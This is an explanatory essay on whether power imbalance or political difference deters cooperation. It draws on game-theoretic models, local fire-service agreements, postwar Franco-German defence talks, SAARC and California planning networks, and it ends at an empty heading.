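# Does power asymmetry among partners deter cooperation on shared commitments?

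## What power imbalance, political difference and willingness to cooperate mean

Partners in a joint undertaking are rarely equals. States, local governments, firms and, more recently, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models make promises to one another despite large differences in size and wealth, and often in politics. Researchers in several fields have asked whether such differences make parties less willing to cooperate. A harder question is whether, and when, an imbalance of power deters cooperation more than a difference in politics does.

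Suppose a city of 40,000 people and a neighbouring town of 2,000, governed by rival parties, consider sharing a fire service. If the town council votes no, the vote alone does not show whether the councillors feared the city's greater power, disliked its governing party or thought the price too high.

Elkhorn, Wisconsin, has roughly this kind of arrangement, in which taxpayers of the city and three small towns fund one fire department. TMJ4's *Elkhorn Fire* (2026), a local television report, says that the town of LaFayette gave notice in December 2025, which would leave a gap of nearly $300,000. Sugar Creek followed within six months. Its chairman said that the town was looking for more efficient ways to spend its money, and that the station's reporting on the department's problems had helped it decide. He did not mention size or party in his explanation. A study of asymmetry has to allow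 for partners that leave for other reasons.

### Power asymmetry

Power asymmetry is a difference between partners in size, resources or influence over joint decisions. These often go together, but not always. Size is measured in people, staff or, between states, soldiers and output. Resources are the money, equipment and expertise a partner can contribute. A town of 2,000 with a power station on its land, for example, may have more tax revenue per head than the city next door. Influence is a partner's ability to get its way when the partners disagree, and it depends on things like who drafts the contract and how many votes each side has on the joint board.

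Size is also a weaker guide than one might expect to which partner needs the other. Blåka, Magnussen and colleagues, in *What's in it for the big ones?*, interviewed people in six Norwegian cities and the municipalities around them. The smaller municipalities wanted scale and better services. The cities expected no efficiency gains and often faced extra coordination costs. They joined for regional influence, because others expected them to help, and because a united front, which they needed their smaller neighbours to form, attracts state investment.

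These differences affect bargaining through each party's outside option, which is what it can get by not joining or by leaving. Open University's *Power*, a teaching text on relations between states, calls this the fall-back position. The state that can gain most without a deal has the most influence over how the partners divide the gains, because it can credibly threaten to walk away.

Kim, Pinkley and Fragale (2005), in *Power Dynamics in Negotiation*, give a numerical example that fits the fire service well. Suppose a town gets 100 points of benefit by going alone and values what the city brings to a deal at 110. The city gets 200 alone and values what the town brings at 220. Under an older formula, which divides the value of the deal by the value of the alternative, both sides score 1.1 and so count as equally powerful. But the city would refuse an equal split of the 330 total, because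 its share of 165 is 35 less than it gets alone. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate in two stages. Each side first receives what it would get alone, which leaves a surplus of 30. From that surplus, each side then receives the value it adds for its partner beyond what the partner would get alone, which is 20 for the town (220 − 200) and 10 for the city (110 − 100). The town ends with 120 and the city with 210.

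So the city takes 63.6 percent of the total while the town takes two thirds of the surplus. Whether that counts as a lopsided deal depends on which of the two figures one looks at. (Kim and colleagues offer the two-stage rule as a proposition for others to test.)

All of this assumes both sides know the numbers, and usually they don't. Kim and colleagues distinguish potential power, the underlying capacity to get benefits from a deal, from perceived power, each negotiator's estimate of that capacity. Negotiators misjudge how much an alternative offers, how likely it is to materialise and how much it matters to the person weighing it. If the town's councillors admire the city's fire engines and know nothing about its other potential partners, they will tend to assume there are many, and so overrate the city's outside option.

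Perceived asymmetry, the imbalance as a partner judges it, can therefore differ from what population or revenue data show and from what the partners have signed. *Navigating political dilemmas*, a study of a Norwegian health trust and the municipalities it works with, quotes a cooperation agreement "between equal parties". Municipal informants nevertheless said the trust was often dominant, for example when the two sides drafted agreements. The municipalities then began to coordinate their input, and the dialogue became more balanced without requiring any change in population or budget.

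Measuring perceptions requires a survey, and the results can depend on which partner answers. *Aspects of Equality in Mandatory Partnerships*, also from Norway, tests two scales for partnerships between hospitals and municipalities, one for equality in learning and expertise and one for equality over contracts. Both scales record the municipalities' view, and a hospital might score the same partnership differently. The choice of measure also affects what a null result means. Even if population ratios do not predict refusals, the partners who refused may still have felt less powerful.

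### Political difference and shared commitment

Political difference means a difference in party, ideology, regime type or policy aims. Party is the easiest of these to record but sometimes the least informative, because two councils can agree or disagree about making a fire crew full-time whether or not the same party runs them.

Political difference is symmetric, since the city differs from the town as much as the town differs from the city, whereas power asymmetry involves a stronger and a weaker partner. The claim that imbalance deters cooperation is mostly about the weaker partner, so averaging both partners' willingness to cooperate could hide any deterrent effect.

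A shared commitment is an undertaking that several parties make together and that requires each of them to give something up. Thurmaier and Wood, whose scheme appears in the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interlocal Relations*, place agreements between local governments on four levels: communication, coordination, cooperation and consolidation. Communication, such as an occasional phone call between two fire chiefs, requires neither side to give anything up. Consolidation, the full merger of a city and town, leaves no separate partners who could break a promise. Most of the interesting questions about asymmetry arise between these two levels, in what specialists call inter-municipal cooperation, where local governments provide a service or make plans together. Small partners are common there. OECD's *Why engage in inter-municipal co-operation* puts the average municipality in its member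 countries at around 10,500 inhabitants, with about a quarter of municipalities below 2,000.

### What counts as cooperating

Studies use the word "cooperation" for at least five outcomes. Stated willingness is what people say they would do. *Local council members' view on inter-municipal cooperation* uses a survey of council members in 59 German municipalities, who were asked whether their own municipality should provide services with its neighbours. Those with more political power to lose were more likely to oppose it. These answers show what politicians think, but a council can favour cooperation in a survey and never sign an agreement. Joining means signing one. Effort after joining is how much a partner puts in, and it can be low without any breach, as when a municipality enjoys a shared service and pays less than its share. Compliance means keeping to the terms, and duration is how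 long the arrangement lasts.

Whether partners comply with an agreement is separate from how long they stay in it, as a fire-service dispute in Florida shows. WTXL's *Leon County gives Tallahassee 30 days to fix fire service agreement violations* describes a letter in which the county accused the city of failing to adopt flat fire charges from fiscal year 2024 and of raising charges on its own in fiscal year 2025. Those complaints concerned compliance, whereas the city commissioners' vote in September 2025 to end the agreement when it expires in 2028 concerned duration. In November 2026, *Tentative city-county fire service deal could end months of feuding* (Smith, 2026) reported a proposed 20-year agreement between the same two governments, so a researcher who had coded the pair as a failure that summer would have had to reconsider by winter.

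States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to comply with an agreement but may be less likely to join one. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models cooperation between states as two linked phases, bargaining over terms and then carrying out the deal. A long future makes cheating less attractive because the victim can retaliate later. But it also makes the terms more worth fighting over, so each side has a reason to hold out and delay.

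Who signs an agreement also determines whose compliance can be studied. Feiock, in *Institutional Collective Action and Local Governance*, points out that partners who foresee trouble with enforcement have less reason to sign. Suppose that imbalance deters every small town except those with an unusually trustworthy city next door. Compliance among the pairs that signed would then look excellent, and a researcher who studied only those pairs would conclude that imbalance does no harm.

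### Two games

Much of the theory and nearly all of the laboratory work use one of two simple games. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, each of the two players either keeps a deal or cheats on it. The table gives yearly payoffs, the city's first and the town's second.

| | Town keeps the deal | Town cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **City keeps the deal** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **City cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The city earns more by cheating whatever the town does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the town cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the town cheats. The same is true for the town. If they play only once, both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

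Neighbours play the game repeatedly. Feiock observes that fixed borders force local governments to keep dealing with each other, so one that cheats has to expect retaliation. Let δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next year relative to this year, and suppose that one act of cheating ends cooperation for good. Keeping the deal is then worth 3/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the deal is worth at least as much as cheating when δ is at least 1/2.

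If the city has an outside option, it can leave after a breakdown and earn 2 a year alone, while the town still gets 1. The city's value of cheating rises to 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), and it keeps the deal only if δ is at least 2/3. The town's threshold stays at 1/2. Both partners have the same contract and the same immediate payoff from cheating, but the city needs more patience to cooperate because it loses less if the deal breaks down.

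The linear public goods game suits larger groups and lets effort vary by degrees. Each player has an endowment, decides how much of it to pay into a common pool, and keeps the rest. Every unit in the pool returns a fixed amount to every player, whoever paid it. With endowment *e*, own contribution *c* and return *m*, a player earns *e* − *c* + *m* × (sum of all contributions). The dilemma arises when *m* is below 1 while *m* times the number of players is above 1. With four players, 10 units each and *m* = 0.5, the payoffs look like this:

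| Who pays in all 10 units | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 20 | – |
| Three | 15 | 25 |
| One | 5 | 15 |
| Nobody | – | 10 |

Experimenters create asymmetry by giving players unequal endowments or returns. If one player starts with 25 units and the other three with 5 each, full contribution still leaves everyone with 20, but the rich player loses 5 and each poor player gains 15. Unequal endowments also make effort ambiguous. A rich player who contributes 10 of 25 units gives twice as much as a poor player who contributes all 5, but a much smaller share. Some disagreements over whether the strong or the weak cooperate more may come down to whether contributions are measured as amounts or as shares.

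### What a fair comparison needs

Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly study dyads, which are pairs of partners, and treat each pair as one unit. Elkhorn and its three towns make six dyads. The method is convenient, but it fits this case poorly. LaFayette's departure left a shortfall in a budget that all the others shared, so the pairs were not independent.

Typically a researcher then fits a regression, an equation that predicts the outcome from several factors at once. Here is one with made-up numbers, for pairs of municipalities that might share a fire service:

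probability of a joint service = 0.50 − 0.04 × ln(population ratio) − 0.06 × (1 if different parties govern, otherwise 0)

Each coefficient is the difference in the outcome associated with one more unit of that factor, among pairs that are alike on the other. Which factor deters cooperation more depends on how unequal the partners are, so the coefficients alone (0.06 for political difference and 0.04 for power imbalance) don't rank them. One unit of imbalance, which is measured as a logarithm, means a size ratio of about 2.7 to 1. The invented city is 20 times as large as the town, and ln(20) is about 3, so the imbalance lowers the probability by 0.12, twice the effect of party. If the city were only twice as large, the imbalance would lower it by about 0.03, half the effect of party. Statistical significance doesn't rank the factors either, because it concerns how sure one can be that a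 coefficient differs from zero, and a small effect can be very certain.

Saying that power imbalance deters cooperation more than political difference, or less, therefore requires measuring both factors on the same partners, against the same outcome, and on scales that allow a comparison (a typical difference in each, say, or the actual gap in a named case). We cannot rank them by comparing a study of size in Norway with a study of party in Florida, or a study of who signs with a study of who stays. The comparison should also cover the same service. Strebel and Bundi (2023), in *A policy-centred approach to inter-municipal cooperation*, show that characteristics of the policy area affect how much municipalities cooperate, and Feiock expects agreements on water or refuse, where partners can meter what each receives, to come more easily than agreements on fire or police.

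Power imbalance and political difference are hard to separate, even when both are measured on the same partners. Where cities vote one way and the countryside another, the most unequal pairs are also the most politically divided. Some measures also combine the two. Feiock treats similar populations as a sign of both shared preferences and balanced power, so a finding that similar communities cooperate more would not show which of these explains the cooperation. The two factors may also compound each other. According to the OECD chapter, political differences can worsen the tensions that come from unequal negotiating power, particularly where long-term goals diverge. If so, the effect of imbalance depends on the degree of political difference, and the regression needs an interaction term.

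There are three competing views about what such a comparison would find. The first is that weaker partners hold back from stronger ones because they expect poor terms now or worse ones later. The fear of worse terms later is the commitment problem, in which, as Tingley puts it, an actor who expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit that strength. The second is that political differences are the larger obstacle, because parties trust and understand those who resemble them and tend to form ties with them, which sociologists call homophily. The third is that a dominant partner can make cooperation easier, since it may gain enough from the joint undertaking to carry much of the cost itself and hold the others to their promises.

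## The view that weaker partners hold back from stronger ones

A weaker partner can have sound reasons to turn down a deal that would leave it better off. The stronger partner may gain more from the deal, or may change the terms once the weaker one depends on it. The weaker partner also gives up decisions it used to make alone, and the stronger one may choose which proposals reach a vote.

An invented example helps compare these reasons. A town gets 3 a year on its own, and the city next door gets 6. Together they would produce 15, and they agree that the town will take 6 and the city 9. Each gains 3, so a council that looked only at its own budget would sign.

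### Relative gains

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that governments routinely compare their partners' gains with their own. He was defending realism, which starts from the absence of any authority above states, against scholars who believed that international institutions could help states cooperate despite that absence. Those scholars worried mainly about cheating. Grieco answered that a state may refuse even a deal that nobody would break, because its partner would gain more and may later become an opponent.

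He put the idea into a formula, U = V − k(W − V), where V is a state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. In the example both sides gain 3, so there is no gap and k makes no difference. If they instead divide the 15 in proportion to what each produces alone, which many people would call fair, the town takes 5 and the city 10. The town then gains 2 and the city gains 4, so the deal is worth 2 − 2k to the town. If k is above 1, the town turns down an offer that would raise its income by two thirds.

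But the city can also have its own k. If k is 1 on both sides, each insists on at least 2 of the 6 units of surplus, which leaves many deals both would accept. As k rises, the acceptable range narrows towards an equal split. So under the formula alone, a weak partner has no more reason to refuse than a strong one.

The argument applies specifically to weak partners only if strong ones usually gain more. Desai (2010), in *The Political Economy of Regional Cooperation in South Asia*, gives two reasons why they might. Powerful members of a trading bloc can use their market and bargaining power to take most of the gains, and opening up to trade can impose heavier adjustment costs on small economies even when nobody bargains unfairly. Desai proposes compensating the members who lose out.

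The size of k matters a great deal, but nobody can observe it directly. Grieco expected it to be larger over security than over trade, and larger between old adversaries than between old allies, so political difference is already part of this mechanism. A gap may stop hostile neighbours from signing even if friendly ones would ignore it.

A town might mind that a city gained more because the city could use its extra gain against the town later, so concern about relative gains is partly a worry about future bargaining. Envy is another possible explanation, but a weaker one.

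### The commitment problem

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the standard account of the worry that holds weaker partners back. Fearon asks why states go to war when both lose something by fighting, so that some peaceful settlement must always be better for both. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which he works out for a state whose power is growing.

In his model, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 each year. Every year A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. In an example with invented numbers, each year counts for 0.9 of the year before, so receiving 1 every year forever is worth 10 today. War reduces B's payoff by 2. A would win a war fought this year with probability 0.5, and one fought in any later year with probability 0.6.

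If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. If it waits until next year, fighting would bring only 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. A will know this and from then on leave B only 0.2 a year, just enough to make fighting pointless. Even if A lets B have everything in the first year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to B, less than the 3 it can expect from fighting now, so B fights. Yet an equal split every year would have given each side 5, more than either can expect from war.

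Fearon's general condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where δ is the weight on next year, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and c is B's cost of fighting. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.02, so the condition holds.

Neither state in this model has hidden motives, and both agree about which is stronger. B "fears the peace it will have to accept", in Fearon's words, and does not expect A to attack it later. A town can therefore distrust a deal with the city without thinking badly of the city's officials.

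In the model, war results from a change in relative power that both sides can see coming. A fixed imbalance does not cause it. If A's chance of winning were 0.6 from the start, B would take its 0.2 every year and neither side would fight. Fearon writes about war, so applying his argument to partnerships means treating a refusal to join as the counterpart of an attack. The argument then holds best where joining makes the weaker partner weaker, for instance because the town sells its fire engines and lets its crew go.

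In the fire-service example, suppose the town does that. With probability *q*, the city later reopens the contract and leaves the town with 1. The town can no longer fall back on 3, because it has no crew. Its expected payoff from joining is 6(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, or 6 − 5*q*. It joins only if that is at least 3, so *q* can be no higher than 0.6.

At *q* = 0.7 the town expects 2.5 and refuses. The city then loses the 3 it would have gained under the agreed terms, even if it never meant to reopen them. It could solve this by paying the town 0.5 on signing. A signing payment does not work in the war example, where even the whole of the first year's prize is too little. Guaranteeing the town an exit worth 2.5 would also work, because the town's expected payoff becomes 6 − 3.5*q* and the highest *q* it would accept rises to about 0.86.

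A limit of 0.6 is fairly high. The town accepts a better than even chance of bad treatment because the joint service is so productive. If the two together produced only 11, and agreed on 4 and 7, the town's expected payoff would be 4 − 3*q* and it would refuse at any *q* above one third. So fear of renegotiation should matter most where the gains from cooperating are modest. It also matters more if *q* rises with the imbalance, as it would if a larger city could walk away more easily. The view depends on *q* rising in this way, which the arithmetic does not establish.

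### Autonomy and control of the agenda

A town that shares a fire service with a larger city can lose control over it even if the city keeps every promise. Before joining, the town's council decides how many firefighters to employ. Afterwards a joint board decides, and if votes are proportional to population, a town of 2,000 has one vote in 21 beside a city of 40,000 and loses every disagreement. Two towns of equal size would also give up sole control, but neither could outvote the other.

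If the council values making its own decisions at 1, the payoff from joining falls to 5 − 5*q*, and the town now refuses at any *q* above 0.4. If the council values this independence at more than 3, the town refuses even when *q* is zero, and an outsider who looked only at the accounts would not understand why. Some of the benefit of independence may go to the politicians rather than the town, since the German council members who had more political power to lose were more likely to oppose shared services.

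The stronger partner may also control the agenda. Suppose three workable plans for the fire service would each produce 15 but give the town 4.5, 6 or 7. If the city's staff write the proposal and the town can only say yes or no, they will put forward the plan that gives it 4.5. The town will accept, since it would get only 3 by refusing. By itself, control of the agenda changes how the partners divide the gains without stopping them from signing. But because the town gains less from the deal, it will accept less risk of renegotiation. Its payoff is now 4.5 − 3.5*q*, and the limit on *q* drops to about 0.43.

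The table applies each consideration separately to the original deal.

| What differs from the original deal | Highest *q* at which the town joins |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| The town minds the city gaining more (*k* = 0.1) | 0.50 |
| The city writes the proposal and offers 4.5 | 0.43 |
| The town values deciding for itself at 1 | 0.40 |
| The town can leave and still get 2.5 | 0.86 |

The figure for relative gains assumes that the total stays at 15 after a renegotiation. The town is then 2 below where it started and the city is 8 above, so even a *k* of 0.1 lowers the value of the deal by another 1. These values are illustrative, and other values would change the order of the rows.

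### France and West Germany, 1945–65

Postwar Western Europe is a hard test of these arguments because its governments shared an opponent in the Soviet Union, which should have pushed them to cooperate. Byun (2021), in *Regional security cooperation against hegemonic threats*, argues that neighbours facing a potential hegemon, a state strong enough to dominate their region, are less likely to cooperate closely when power is unevenly distributed among the prospective partners. In his account, the weaker partners delay and obstruct because they expect much of the coalition's new military strength to go to their stronger neighbour, as larger forces and greater freedom of action.

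France can be called the weaker partner because West Germany had more people and more heavy industry, even though in 1950 France had an army and West Germany had none. French leaders could foresee how strong an army built on those resources would be. This is close to the situation Fearon describes, in which the danger comes from a future shift in power, and Byun cites his discussion of it.

After the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States pressed its allies to accept German soldiers in the defence of Western Europe. René Pleven, the French prime minister, responded in October with a plan for a European army. Germans would serve in small units under European command, without a national army or general staff, while France would keep some forces outside the scheme. Six governments signed a treaty in May 1952 to create the European Defence Community. On 30 August 1954 the French National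 Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to end its debate without ratifying the treaty, and the community was never formed. West Germany joined NATO the following year with a national army, the outcome Pleven had tried to prevent.

Byun draws on French, American, British and NATO records. They include Foreign Minister Robert Schuman's statement to the North Atlantic Council in September 1950, his letter to the American secretary of state in January 1952, and a report by the National Defence Commission in Paris two days before the vote. He also uses CIA assessments from 1953, including one titled "The Deteriorating Position of France". Much of this material shows how American and British officials interpreted French motives, and many of the French statements are taken from other historians' work. This is normal for such a study, but American officials wanted German troops and may have been quick to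 interpret any French objection as obstruction.

Other explanations fit parts of the story, and Byun cites the main works behind them. Josef Joffe credits European cooperation to the United States, whose troops protected each country from its neighbours as well as from Moscow. On that account, French leaders could safely obstruct cooperation because the Americans would defend France anyway. Michael Creswell and Marc Trachtenberg argue that French leaders were privately more willing to accept German recovery than their public statements suggested, a reading that Mark Sheetz disputes. If Creswell and Trachtenberg are right, much of the resistance came from parliament and public opinion and had less to do with strategic calculation.

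The most important alternative explanation here is memory. German armies had invaded France in 1870, 1914 and 1940, which was reason enough for a French deputy to vote against German rearmament, whatever the two countries' relative power. Political differences explain less, because by 1949 both countries were democracies and both governments feared the Soviet Union.

A comparison within the same pair of countries helps a little. In 1951 France signed a treaty to pool coal and steel production with West Germany, and in 1957 it joined the same neighbour in the European Economic Community. The partners and their history had not changed, yet France accepted a common market and refused a common army. Both Grieco and Fearon would lead one to expect this, since a partner can turn soldiers against its neighbour more directly than it can turn steel quotas. (Memories of invasion might also weigh more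 heavily on a vote about armies, so the comparison does not dispose of that rival.)

Later events also fit this view. West Germany promised in 1954 not to build nuclear weapons, and France tested one in 1960. President Charles de Gaulle then courted the West German government, and its lukewarm response reportedly disappointed him. If French reluctance came from fear of becoming the junior partner, it should have eased once France had a weapon that its neighbour could not have. A change in the Soviet threat is a less likely cause. Byun cites the historian Georges-Henri Soutou, who finds that French officials remained pessimistic about Moscow after a brief thaw in 1956. However, de Gaulle had other reasons for wanting a European partner independent of Washington, and this evidence covers only one pair of countries.

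### India and its neighbours

India is far larger than the other members of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC), which seven governments founded in 1985. In 2012, India had 1.24 billion of the region's 1.65 billion people and roughly 81 percent of its economic output, according to *India and SAARC* (Reza, 2016). Trade among the members made up about 5 percent of their total trade in 2011, compared with around 25 percent in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and 60 percent in the European Union.

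According to Desai, several members have limited trade with India because they see it as a security risk and a potential source of economic domination. Governments in this position put up non-tariff barriers, delay paperwork and favour imports from elsewhere "even at considerable disadvantage to themselves". Since they accept this disadvantage to avoid dependence, their stated fears are probably sincere. But Desai also describes local industries that stir up fear of the larger economy to protect themselves from competition, so some of the fear of domination reported in newspapers may be lobbying.

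We cannot tell from SAARC's overall record whether power asymmetry or hostility between its members did the damage. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, both claim Kashmir and both have nuclear weapons. Desai himself blames SAARC's poor record on both the skewed balance of power and hostile relations between members, without saying how much each contributed. Karki also cites both causes in *Power asymmetry has been disrupting cooperation*, a column in a Nepali newspaper. Karki describes smaller states turning to outside powers such as China because they feel insecure next to India, then concludes that regional cooperation will fail unless South Asia settles its internal disputes.

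The members' first reactions are somewhat more informative. Bangladesh, one of the smaller neighbours, proposed the organisation. Reza reports that Nepal, Sri Lanka, the Maldives and Bhutan accepted quickly, partly because they saw it as a forum for asserting identities distinct from India's. Pakistan hesitated because its leaders suspected that India was behind the proposal and would use the organisation to consolidate its dominance.

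In 2012, India's economy was about 8 times the size of Pakistan's, 98 times Nepal's and more than 1,000 times Bhutan's. If imbalance alone made governments hesitate, Bhutan should have been the most reluctant and Pakistan among the least, but the order was closer to the reverse. Political hostility is a better explanation than size for Pakistan's reluctance to join, although Pakistani officials expressed that hostility as a fear of Indian dominance.

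India hesitated too. Its officials worried that the smaller states would "gang up" on it, and it joined partly to avoid blame for blocking the idea. The founders required unanimous decisions, which gave every member a veto, and excluded bilateral and contentious issues from the agenda. This exclusion served the small members less well, since most of their disputes were with India and they could not raise them at SAARC meetings. Reza notes that many observers attribute these rules to the rivalry between India and Pakistan.

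The weakest members joined readily, but the smaller economies kept limiting their trade with India. Imbalance may have affected what members were willing to do after signing more than whether they signed. A government risks little by signing a charter that requires unanimity, but opening its market to a much larger neighbour is harder to undo, because factories that close under competition may not reopen.

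ASEAN makes a useful comparison because Indonesia had also used force against a neighbour, Malaysia, before the organisation began. Desai gives three political reasons why the other members worked with it anyway. A new Indonesian government had ended the conflict and wanted a fresh start, all the members feared communism, and the only outside power they could turn to was the United States, which was already working with Indonesia. But the imbalance was also much milder, since Indonesia had only about two fifths of ASEAN's population and a third of its output, so the comparison changes both the politics and the degree of imbalance.

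Pakistan's President Zia-ul-Haq gave the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, a different explanation. He said Indonesia's President Suharto had told him that ASEAN succeeded because its largest member deliberately played a docile role. Zia added that he would leave the rest unsaid. He was a rival making a point about India, but his story fits the commitment problem quite well. A large state's neighbours care about what it is likely to do with its size, and years of restraint can lower their estimate of *q* even if the state remains just as large.

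### Fear of domination among local governments

Local governments have no armies and have rarely fought wars with each other, so they are a better test of whether a power imbalance deters cooperation in the absence of military hostility. Researchers on local government treat imbalance as an obstacle. Lee, Feiock and Lee (2012), in *Competitors and Cooperators*, list an imbalance in power and resources among the things that may hamper collaboration, along with distrust, conflicting interests and the wish to keep local autonomy. But they take the list from earlier work by Visser and do not present it as a finding.

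Lee and colleagues surveyed organisations involved in economic development in the Orlando metropolitan area of Florida about their ties. They tested whether pairs that saw each other as competitors or as cooperators were more likely to collaborate. To allow for pairs that share a member, they compared the real result with results from repeatedly shuffled data. Both perceptions were related to who worked with whom. Lee and colleagues argue that a competitive motive may even support regional arrangements, since a government that stays out risks isolation. A council can therefore join because it sees its larger neighbour as a rival.

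The Norwegian municipal informants who found their health trust dominant come closer to stating a fear of domination, but they were describing a partnership they were already in, not giving a reason to stay out of one.

Many small municipalities hand the running of a service to a larger neighbour, known as the host. This arrangement is common in European health services, and it raises the question of autonomy directly because one side runs the service and the other mainly receives it. In Sweden, executive officers in 61 municipalities with formal cooperation in planning, environment and supervision mostly reported better services and easier recruitment. They generally did not report lower costs, and they found the work harder to steer. Officers in host municipalities reported better experiences than those in municipalities that had handed over the work.

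That difference would make sense if the partner that gives up control bears more of the drawbacks of cooperation. But it concerns who runs the service, which is not quite the same as who is larger, and a less positive report does not show a fear of domination. All 61 municipalities had also agreed to cooperate, so the survey missed any council that was too fearful to sign.

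## The view that political differences are the larger obstacle

On this second view, political disagreements stop more partnerships than fear of a stronger partner does. Two neighbouring towns with equal populations and budgets, neither able to outvote the other, can still fail to share a fire service because one council wants a full-time crew and the other wants volunteers and a lower tax rate. The view draws on homophily, the preference for similar partners. If that preference extends to politics, councils will work mostly with councils whose politics resemble their own, whatever their relative size.

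### Costs of reaching and keeping an agreement

Feiock's approach to local cooperation predicts that governments will work together when the benefits exceed the transaction costs of finding terms that suit everyone, bargaining over them and enforcing the result. In *Political Homophily and Collaboration in Regional Planning Networks*, Gerber, Henry and Lubell (2013) add politics to this approach, arguing that political differences make it harder to find terms and bargain over them, and that officials can also lose votes because of these differences.

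Political differences can leave the invented town and city with less room to find terms they both accept. Alone they produce 3 and 6 a year. Together they produce 15, a surplus of 6, if both want the same fire service. If every workable plan is a compromise worth 2 less to each of them, the total drops to 11 and the surplus to 2. If compromise reduces the value to each by more than 3, they are better off apart.

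A side payment would not help once political differences have used up the surplus, because neither partner has a gain to pay it from. The city could win over a town that feared renegotiation by paying it 0.5 on signing, because the city still had a gain to share.

Bargaining over the terms also gets harder, because a shared service moves money between communities. Gerber and colleagues cite surveys by Alesina and his co-authors in which people supported redistribution less when the recipients differed from themselves, and they expect the same reluctance between cities. A council whose voters dislike subsidising the other city will hold out for a larger share. For each year they spend negotiating, the two cities lose whatever surplus the shared service would have brought them.

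Political differences can still cause problems after partners sign a contract. The contract can set this year's charges, but it can't settle whether to build a new station in year twelve. Partners with similar politics can leave that question open at fairly low risk, while those whose voters want different things have to negotiate it in advance or expect a quarrel later. Officials who foresee the quarrel may prefer not to commit for long.

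However, this kind of distrust need not stop partners from cooperating. *Collaboration networks among local elected officials* (2010) reports that participants were more likely to create mechanisms that made partners more trustworthy when collaboration carried greater commitment risks. Political differences might therefore lead to longer contracts and closer monitoring, which a study that only counts partnerships would miss.

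Finally, political differences can put officials' own jobs at risk. A mayor who signs with a town that votes the other way may lose support at the next election or face a recall, and elected officials can dismiss appointed staff. Gerber and colleagues concede that it is hard to find clear cases of voters punishing anyone for joining a regional plan, but they argue that politicians may act on the perceived threat anyway. That is plausible but hard to test, because cautious politicians would avoid the agreements that might have provoked their voters.

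Either partner can face any of these problems. If they are the main obstacle, the city should refuse to cooperate about as often as the town does, whereas if the main obstacle is fear of domination, most refusals should come from the weaker partner.

### Planning networks in California

Land-use planning is a good test of these ideas because one city's decision to allow dense building can congest its neighbour's roads, and the neighbour has little power to prevent it. Between March and November 2006, Gerber and colleagues surveyed people involved in land-use, transport and environmental planning in five California regions. Response rates ranged from 25 to 46 percent. Of the 752 people who answered, they analysed the 376 who represented a city or county.

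Several conditions made a political effect harder to find. Many Californian cities hold nonpartisan elections and employ professional managers, and the five regions had planning processes designed to bring governments together across political lines. The regions were also not a random sample, because practitioners had recommended them as some of the most innovative and successful in the state.

Respondents named the governments they had collaborated with on regional land-use issues in the previous three years. The question did not separate formal from informal collaboration, so a tie could mean a joint project or an exchange of data. Some ties would count only as communication on Thurmaier and Wood's scale, so the outcome includes ties looser than a shared commitment.

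Gerber and colleagues measured the political distance between two governments using the share of voters registered with each of six parties in October 2004. They squared the difference in each party's share, added the squares and took the square root. If one city is 55 percent Democratic and 25 percent Republican, another is 35 percent Democratic and 45 percent Republican, and their shares for the other four parties are equal, the distance is √(20² + 20²), or about 28. Distances between actual pairs ranged from about 0.5 to 66.

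Pairs in a network are not independent, so Gerber and colleagues used an exponential random graph model, which treats the whole network as the outcome. The model accounts for the distances between governments and for general patterns, such as the tendency of two governments with a common partner to work with each other. The software simulates thousands of networks and searches for coefficients that make the simulated networks match the real one on average.

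The coefficients apply to the odds of a tie, which are the probability of a tie divided by the probability of no tie. If the coefficient is *b*, a distance of *d* multiplies the odds by e^(*bd*). The table shows this multiplier for some convenient distances, using the model with all the controls.

| Difference between two governments | Coefficient | Example | Change in the odds of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
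| Party registration | −0.016 | 28 points | 36% lower |
| Median household income | −0.021 | $20,000 | 34% lower |
| Latino share of population | −0.020 | 20 points | 33% lower |
| Urban share of population | −0.011 | 20 points | 20% lower |
| Total population | −0.030 | – | no clear effect |
| Population growth | −0.002 | – | no clear effect |
| Distance in miles | −0.149 per 10 miles | 10 miles | 14% lower |
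| Two cities that share a border | 1.624 | – | about 5 times as high |
| One is a city, the other a county | 0.869 | – | 2.4 times as high |

In the Sacramento region, 15 percent of possible pairs of governments had a tie. If that were the probability for two governments with identical politics, a political distance of 28 would reduce it to about 10 percent. This effect is noticeable but much smaller than that of sharing a border.

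The estimate is also rather uncertain. The coefficient was −0.026 when political distance was the only difference in the model, −0.019 after Gerber and colleagues added income and Latino share, and −0.016 in the full model. Some shrinkage is to be expected because places with more Democrats also tend to have larger nonwhite populations (correlation 0.67). In the full model, the coefficient is significant only at the 10 percent level. A 95 percent interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about −0.034 to 0.002. For the same two cities, that ranges from a 60 percent fall in the odds to a slight rise. Election returns and later registration data gave similar but noisier results.

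The null result for population is weak evidence about whether power imbalance deters cooperation. Gerber and colleagues included population as a guide to what a city wants from land-use policy and is able to administer, and they measured it as the logarithm of the absolute difference. A city of 40,000 and a town of 2,000 differ by 38,000 people, as do cities of 500,000 and 462,000, but only the first pair is lopsided. Henry compared power with ideology more directly in a 2011 study.

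Income gaps are harder to interpret than political ones. In the table, a $20,000 gap in household income matters about as much as the political gap. Gerber and colleagues treat income as a sign of preferences, because richer communities have tended to want lower density and more open space. But an income gap is also partly a gap in resources, and the coefficient would look the same if a poorer town avoided a richer one because it expected to lose disagreements with it.

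### Voters and officials

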